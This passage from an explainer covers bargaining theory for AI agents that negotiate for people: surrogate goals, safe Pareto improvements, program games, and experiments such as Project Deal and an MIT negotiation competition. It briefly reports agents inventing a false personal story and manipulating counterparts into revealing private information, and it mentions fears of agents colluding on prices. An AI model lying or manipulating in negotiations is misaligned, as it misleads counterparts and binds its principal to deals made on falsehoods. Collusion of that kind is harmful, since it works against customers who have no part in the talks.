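The assumption about equivalent games resembles Nash's axiom that the units of utility don't matter, but it also requires that the names of the moves don't matter. Real delegates might be bolder when they send a leader than when they send soldiers, even if the penalty for a clash is the same. If so, a country that would have got 2 might get only 1.

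Sometimes one principal can make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot always does better by stealing from the resource, so the second guards it tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and have it value each choice of projects as it would if it were stealing and the second robot were guarding the resource. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. The robots choose their projects as before, but both owners do better.

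### Threats against a substitute

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed a similar change for agents that face threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a business owner, Bob, who uses an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. In this case, the goal makes the agent treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

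Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $600, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to four threats in ten. A threat to advertise then costs Bob an average of

0.4 · 600 + 0.6 · 1,000 = $840

while a threat to burn money costs him only 0.4 · 600 = $240. Alice gets her way as often as before and spends an average of $60 in both cases. So, unlike an agent with an invented minimum price, Bob's agent takes nothing from the other side. Surrogate goals are for cases in which somebody carries out a threat, which never happens in Nash's 1953 model.

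The idea works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burnt money. Otherwise, she will threaten to advertise. Bob's bargaining position must also stay the same, so the agent has to give in to the new threat exactly as often as it would have to the old one. Alice would go back to the old threat if the agent gave in less often, and would have a reason to make more threats if it gave in more often.

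But if the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the agent could instead be made slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but then, if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse her original threats more often than Bob would have wanted.

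### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal this precisely. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement in its directory, or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version it threatens to burn its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to choose between giving in and refusing, and the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. They compared four methods:

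- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the original ones.
- In a three-step procedure, the model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the original threat, and finally responds to the rewritten text. Each step is a separate conversation.
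- The last method is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may refuse more often, since no real harm will follow.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure matched the model's usual responses about equally well, and much better than the prompt did. The procedure had fewer side effects. In 1,216 other situations, nobody was making a threat but the model could stop money from being burnt, and its behaviour should have stayed the same. By the researchers' rough estimate, the three-step procedure changed the probability of intervening by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning by about 9. The prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 if it couldn't.

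The models tested, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. Nobody played Alice in these tests, so they show that an agent can respond in the required way, but not that someone threatening it would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat.

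### Programs that read each other

Aliceland's instruction depends on Bobbesia's, so each side must be able to read the other's. Economists and computer scientists study this in program games, where each principal submits a program that can read the other side's program before acting.

Preston McAfee described a simple case in 1984. In a prisoners' dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. McAfee's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects, so the other principal gets at most 2.

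This is less helpful when the principals want different agreements. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two AI assistants arranging a meeting:

| Both choose | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen when each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, and so submits a program that always insists on the principal's own slot.

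DiGiovanni and colleagues let the programs renegotiate before they act. Each program contains a default, which is the program its principal would have submitted anyway, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
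3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, they carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, they do what the defaults would have done.

In the example, both rules could replace a clash with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0. Two countries on the brink of war could similarly agree to a lottery for the territory that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have.

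A principal can't lose by using such a program if she is certain that other programs won't punish her for it, meaning that they will treat it just as they would have treated its default. If the other program won't renegotiate, or names a different improvement, she gets what her default would have got her. If it names the same improvement, she does at least as well.

### Which improvement?

Two principals may want different improvements. In the desert, a clash could end with Aliceland taking the whole territory, for payoffs of 2 and 0, or with Bobbesia taking it. Both countries would prefer either result to war. But if each parliament insists on the result that favours its own country, the instructions don't match and the commissions resort to armies. Choosing between the two results is therefore a new bargaining problem for the parliaments, although failing to solve it leaves them no worse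 off than they would have been anyway.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept. This set can depend on the other program's set. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that principals have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each principal at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

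In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the minimum is 1 for each principal. Principal 1 can safely offer slot 3 because principal 2 gets 1 from it, the same as from slot 1, which is principal 1's favourite. The offer therefore gives principal 2 no reason to hold out against slot 1. If principal 1 also offered a lottery worth 2 to each of them, principal 2 could refuse slot 1 to get the lottery. Principal 1 therefore has a reason to offer the minimum but not necessarily anything better, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the principals may get no more than the minimum.

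The value of this guarantee depends on what happens when bargaining fails. If A and B can only divide $100 or get nothing, the guarantee is worthless, because an efficient division could leave either of them with nothing. If failure also leads to the suit and countersuit in the earlier example, in which each loses $35, the guarantee ensures that neither ends up below zero, though either could still miss out on any gain from a deal.

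### Will the other side bargain harder?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his co-authors work, considers it an open question when agents would choose to use safe Pareto improvements. One danger is that making conflict less harmful gives each side a reason to demand more, much as insurance can lead people to take more risks.

This could happen in the dispute over the desert. Suppose Aliceland secretly tells its commission not to worry about an unarmed clash. The commission will then always demand the desert. If Bobbesia's commission finds out and still fears an unarmed clash as much as a war, it will give way, and Aliceland will get 2 and Bobbesia 0. Bobbesia should therefore agree to the new instructions only if it can verify the goals of Aliceland's commission.

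The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two tests of whether an agent is bargaining as before. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before deciding what to demand. Suppose an AI system demands 60 per cent of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't. The system passes the first test but fails the second. It isn't clear which test the other side should insist on.

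The timing of a surrogate goal may also matter. If a principal gives her agent the goal before anyone decides how hard to bargain, the agent that sets the demands has something to lose from a surrogate threat. If the demands come first, whoever sets them knows that a later clash will be harmless and can risk asking for more.

Both tests concern what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs can check this exactly because they can read each other's code, but people and firms usually can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk also questions the assumption about punishment, since some agents might respond only to whether a counterpart uses safe improvements at all. It adds that the program behind the minimum guarantee needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

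The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable code might also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive. For example, if checking each other's code takes time, two AI systems could each commit to demanding 60 per cent of the same resource before either learns that the other has done so.

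### Promises that anyone can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others could detect by watching the game. Disarmament, for example, is a promise not to take certain actions. The paper also introduced token games, in which the players promise in advance what they will really do after each combination of symbolic moves. Each player then writes down a symbolic move, and they reveal the moves together.

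A token game doesn't give the agents invented goals, so nobody has to check their goals. But the true payoffs must now be equivalent to those of the original game, and in the desert this means that tokens alone can't make a clash less harmful. The outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) are already efficient, so a safe improvement has to leave them unchanged. Equivalent games can differ only in the zero and unit of each country's payoff scale. Keeping the payoffs of 0 and 2 unchanged fixes both, so the payoffs from a clash must stay at −3 as well.

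Payments between the players make more improvements possible, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer if both dare. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2, so conceding plays no part in the original game. The token game uses it:

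| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the players promise to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both dare (5/12) or both swerve (7/12) |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

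Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the two games are equivalent. Neither player is worse off in any row. Both still have a reason to avoid daring together, since that is the worst outcome for each of them.

Payments between the two countries wouldn't help in the desert example, because their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 2 unless both demand the desert. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell a financial contract to an outsider. If utility can be transferred like money, Aliceland and Bobbesia could promise that if both demand the desert, they will keep the peace, worth 1 to each, and each pay 4 to the contract's holder. Each country would then end up with −3, as in a war.

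They sell the contract before they play and share the price. A buyer who thinks there is a 1/16 chance of two demands would pay up to 0.5, so each country gains 0.25 whatever happens. If the buyer is right about the chance, each country expects 1 in total, the same as under the changed instructions. This is the reverse of insurance, because the countries receive money first and pay out if both make demands. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the countries must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.

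### How often do safe improvements exist?

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* concerns how a principal can work out that one game is a safe improvement on another. Suppose she can choose which of three versions of Chicken her agents will play. The first has an extra move that is always worse than another. The second is the same game without that move, and the third is the second with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4. The principal can match each outcome the agents might reach in the first version with one in the third that is better for both players, so she should prefer the third without having to predict which equilibrium they will reach. The same reasoning could help a designer compare two mechanisms that each have several equilibria.

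If the principal may assume any kind of link between the outcomes of different games, checking for a safe improvement is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But under natural assumptions, such as the two about Aliceland's and Bobbesia's commissions, a computer can efficiently find every safe improvement that follows from the assumptions by chaining simple steps like these.

To find out how common safe improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three moves per player to nine, with random payoffs. The table gives percentages of all these games:

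| Method | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agents' goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Token games | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token games in which players can destroy some of their own utility | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token games with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

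Changing the agents' goals, as the parliaments did, rarely produces an improvement in these games, but when it does, the players nearly always want the same one. Payments make improvements far more common, but in about 70 per cent of the games where payments make one possible, only one player can gain. When both can gain, they want different improvements 63 per cent of the time, because with payments they can also disagree about who should pay whom.

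These preferences are based on the assumption that every outcome left after removing the dominated moves is equally likely, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a rough proxy. The payoffs in conflicts between states or firms also aren't random. Many of these conflicts involve something like the war in the desert, which both sides could replace with a less harmful contest, while a random game would contain such a substitute only by chance. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often real principals could use them.

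## How do AI agents bargain for the people they represent?

Safe Pareto improvements depend on agents that follow their instructions closely, and the tests of surrogate goals covered only language models' responses to single threats. Other researchers have let AI agents negotiate with each other, over real goods or in simulations, and recorded what each side got. Some of their results concern how an agent's goal differs from its principal's true utility, and others concern how what the agent tells the other side differs from that goal.

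### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend and an agent built on Claude, the company's language model. Claude first interviewed the participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each participant's answers went into their agent's instructions. After that, nobody could intervene, and the agents posted items in a chat channel, haggled and closed deals without asking their principals. The principals later met to exchange the goods.

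The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. Two used only Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants didn't find out which until they completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

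Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group. The participants worked at an AI company, traded with colleagues and spent their employer's money, so the results may not carry over to strangers with more at stake.

### How well does an agent know what its principal wants?

The Nash solution requires each principal's utility for every possible agreement. The agents in Project Deal had only a short interview from which to infer these utilities. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first.

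A second experiment measured this gap. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices (201 people, according to the French technology site Clubic) each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten. Agents put pairs of books in the same order as their principals 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also reports that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly.

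Suppose two agents swap books because each ranks the other's book higher. If each is right 61 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the swap benefits both principals 37 per cent of the time, helps one and harms the other 48 per cent of the time, and harms both 15 per cent of the time.

A better trading rule wouldn't solve this problem. The book exchange resembles the swap of summer months at the cottage, so top trading cycles would find a core outcome for the agents' rankings. But some participants might still do better by leaving and trading among themselves, because the agents' rankings don't quite match the participants' own preferences.

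Principals also differ in how they brief an agent. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote its instructions. Differences between these people carried over into their agents' results, and delegation even amplified them. So two principals who use the same model may not be equally skilled bargainers, although Nash's symmetry axiom assumes they are. Part of the variation may reflect what people want, since someone in a hurry may be happy with a worse price. The rest comes from a gap between the principal's true utility and the agent's goal.

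### What is a stronger model worth?

Project Deal gives the clearest evidence about agents of unequal quality, because it assigned models to participants at random. In the mixed markets, participants with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than they would have with Haiku. For the 44 items sold by an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

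Anthropic estimates from all 782 deals in the four markets that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. The estimates may be too high because the agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling.

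Such a difference works like bargaining power in the weighted Nash product. Suppose the parties' limits are $20 apart and two Opus agents would split the difference. If Haiku replaces Opus as the buyer's agent, the price rises by about $2.45, and the seller gets about $12.45 of the $20. The Nash solution would give the same amount to a seller with a bargaining power of 0.62 instead of 0.5, although neither principal's preferences have changed.

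The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Both are very close to the midpoint, though deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out to that. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey showed them the results of all four markets, whereas a seller who gets $38 for her bike in an ordinary market wouldn't see that she could have got $65.

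The choice of model also mattered in the book exchange. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and Clubic reports that an agent based on Opus scored 0.12 points more than one based on Haiku. But the score is based on Claude's ranking of the books, so it measures how well an agent did by Claude's estimate of its principal's taste. That ranking put only 61 per cent of pairs in the right order, so the principal would not have benefited from some of that advantage.

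### How close do agents come to the predicted equilibrium?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical prediction. In each of 9,840 simulated negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargain over a product, and the buyer has information about demand that the seller lacks. They alternate offers, each consisting of a quantity and a payment, and delay makes any deal worth less. The prediction is the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can at every point and learns what it can from the other's offers. The instructions contain the payoff formulas, so the agents don't have to guess what their principals want, and any loss must come from how they bargain.

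The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and, before discounting for delay, captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and at the study's discount rates they lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains to delay. The study uses these rates as a stress test, not as estimates of how much delay matters in practice. Two programs can exchange three offers in moments, so delay would matter more if a person had to approve each one.

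Agents that take more rounds can still bargain well. The companies' strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average and were 98.9 per cent efficient, while their weakest took 2.75 rounds and were 91.0 per cent efficient. This may be because the stronger agents kept looking for a better contract while the weaker ones settled for a rough first offer.

In 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, an agent made the more basic mistake of accepting a contract that lost money for its principal. This happened in 0.6 per cent of negotiations between mid-range models and never between the strongest. Neither the Nash solution nor the core allows such contracts, and a few lines of ordinary code could prevent them by checking the profit before an agent signs.

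How the agents divided the gains depended on which company had built them. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Theory can explain why the buyer and seller get unequal shares, since only the buyer knows the demand, but not why the shares depend on the manufacturer. The three companies stayed in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, and when their instructions left out the cost of delay.

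These results qualify Project Deal's finding that the stronger of two models from one company did better. OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the gains as a buyer, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But when the strongest models of different companies bargained with each other, Qwen kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. A firm that chooses its agent by general ability may therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

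### Do the principal's instructions matter?

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted a tough negotiator. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on its price. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance.

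This is weak evidence that instructions make no difference. Participants were given models at random but chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others on average, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of almost $4. The experiment could have missed an effect as large as the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved.

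Anthropic also notes some tension between its results and those of Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform. This may be because the people in their study wrote their own instructions, while in Project Deal Anthropic wrote them from the interviews. Claude may have filled in what an inexperienced negotiator would have left out.

In the book exchange, the company chose the agents' instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points more, a sixth of the difference between Opus and Haiku. A cooperative agent will give up a better book so that somebody else gets one, so it has a goal other than its principal's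 taste in books. Whether this goes against the principal's true utility depends on how much she cares about her colleagues.

Instructions had a much larger effect when they changed a number in the agent's goal than when they changed only its manner. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the instructions tell both agents how much each side loses by waiting. These figures account for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. A principal can choose her own figure, so she can misreport it.

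Rubinstein's game of alternating offers suggests how much a principal could gain from an agent that acts more patient than she is. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent for both sides, the side that makes the first offer gets 53 per cent. If its agent acts as if the reduction were only 5 per cent, and the other side knows this, the share rises to 69 per cent. This is strategic delegation, but the principal doesn't have to pay the salary and bonus that a human agent would expect. In theory she loses nothing through the false patience, because the other side accepts the first offer. If the agents took three rounds to agree, however, 19 per cent of the value would be lost at the principal's true rate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that the best setting varies with the agent's role and model.

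In that study, each agent knew how patient the other was. Outside the laboratory, each side would have as much reason to doubt the other agent's patience as to doubt any secret contract.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

An international competition at MIT compared instructions on a much larger scale, with more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper, analysed about 120,000. Some 250 people each wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent ran on the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer.

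Vaccaro and colleagues then had another language model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest). Warm agents reached more deals in all three cases. In the lease and the job offer, where the parties could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents also earned more points and created more combined value for the two sides. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less than others and dominant agents got more.

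A tougher agent can gain more from each deal but close fewer deals, a trade-off that buyers and sellers also face in Chatterjee and Samuelson's model of sealed offers. An agent that reaches a deal in 80 per cent of its negotiations, at a gain of $45 each, earns an average of $36 per negotiation. One that reaches a deal in 65 per cent, at a gain of $52 each, earns about $34. Whether toughness benefits the principal therefore depends on how often it prevents a deal. Dominant agents did not reach more deals, and their deals created less total value.

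The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare thoroughly before making any offer. It had to set its goals, price range and walk-away point, consider what the other side might want, and keep this analysis private. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7 per cent for the value it claimed, the value it created and the impression it left on its counterparts.

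The competition didn't assign warmth or dominance at random, so people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other respects. But all the agents used the same model and got their payoffs from the case materials, so they differed in how they pursued a given goal.

### What agents reveal

An agent with the right goal can also harm its principal by being too open about it. Liu's simulated agent lost its entire share of the surplus after it disclosed its limit, yet an honest party does reasonably well in Nash's theory, where both sides know each other's preferences. In the holiday sale, a buyer whose $1,000 ceiling is public still gains $45 if the parties split the gains equally, but she gains nothing if the seller can insist on $1,000, as Liu's scripted counterparty could. The harm from disclosure therefore depends on how much power the other side has to make a final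 offer.

In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some agents manipulated others into disclosing private information. One of these agents claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts rated it among the worst.

Letting the agents talk can change the outcome. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer's share between two GPT-5-mini supply-chain agents rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent when they could exchange only numerical offers. With Google's stronger models, the same restriction shifted the outcome in the seller's favour. The payoffs were the same with and without messages, so the messages must have influenced the agents by revealing information or by persuasion.

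Agents also make false statements without being asked to lie. In a conversation about a day out with a participant's dog, one agent in Project Deal wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. Theories of misreporting describe lies that benefit the liar, and this story gave the agent no obvious advantage. But an agent that invents a house move could also invent a competing offer, and its principal would be bound by a deal based on it.

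### Lying to a known rule

No principal in these experiments faced a published bargaining rule and chose what preferences to report under it, so the experiments don't test whether people with AI agents would pretend to be risk-neutral, as Crawford and Varian predict, or overstate what they could get without a deal. Project Deal recorded the limits that people stated in their interviews, which may not have been their true limits. The true payoffs are known in the supply-chain study, but it had no human principals.

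Researchers could observe both gaps at once by assigning each person a limit, announcing that the price will be the midpoint of the two stated limits, and comparing the assigned limit, the limit the person tells the agent, and the limit the agent submits. If limits range from $600 to $1,200, the linear equilibrium predicts that a buyer who would pay $1,000 states about $917. She might tell her agent $917 herself, or she might tell it $1,000 and the agent might submit $917 on its own. The other side couldn't tell the difference, but the buyer would have lied to her agent only in the first case.

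### Norms for negotiating agents

In October 2026, Clubic and the Russian news site The Insider relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. The report's two sources, who were familiar with the company's plans, said it wants to know how lawyers press a client's case and still treat the other side fairly. They said it is also considering when an agent should go back to its principal for approval and how much it should trust the other side's agent. Anthropic declined to comment.

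A principal can sign a document that sets out what her agent may do. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French law, which has had rules for people who act on another's behalf since 1804. The document's effect on the bargaining would depend on who could read it. If only the agent reads it, it keeps the agent within its authority. If the other side reads it too, it can make the agent's refusals believable, like the visible contracts in the theory of delegation.

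Clubic reports that several French companies told the country's competition authority they feared collusion if agents negotiate prices with each other. The agents might cooperate at the expense of customers who have no part in the talks.

Rules of conduct would also leave the differences between models in place. According to Clubic, OpenAI reserves its personal agents, which run on its GPT-6 Astra model, for certain paying subscribers. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that AI agents could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but could widen existing inequalities if the wealthy get the best ones first. In the book exchange, the choice between Opus and Haiku mattered six times as much as the choice between ruthless and cooperative instructions. If that result holds more generally, requiring every agent to be equally polite would do little to prevent those inequalities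 from widening.
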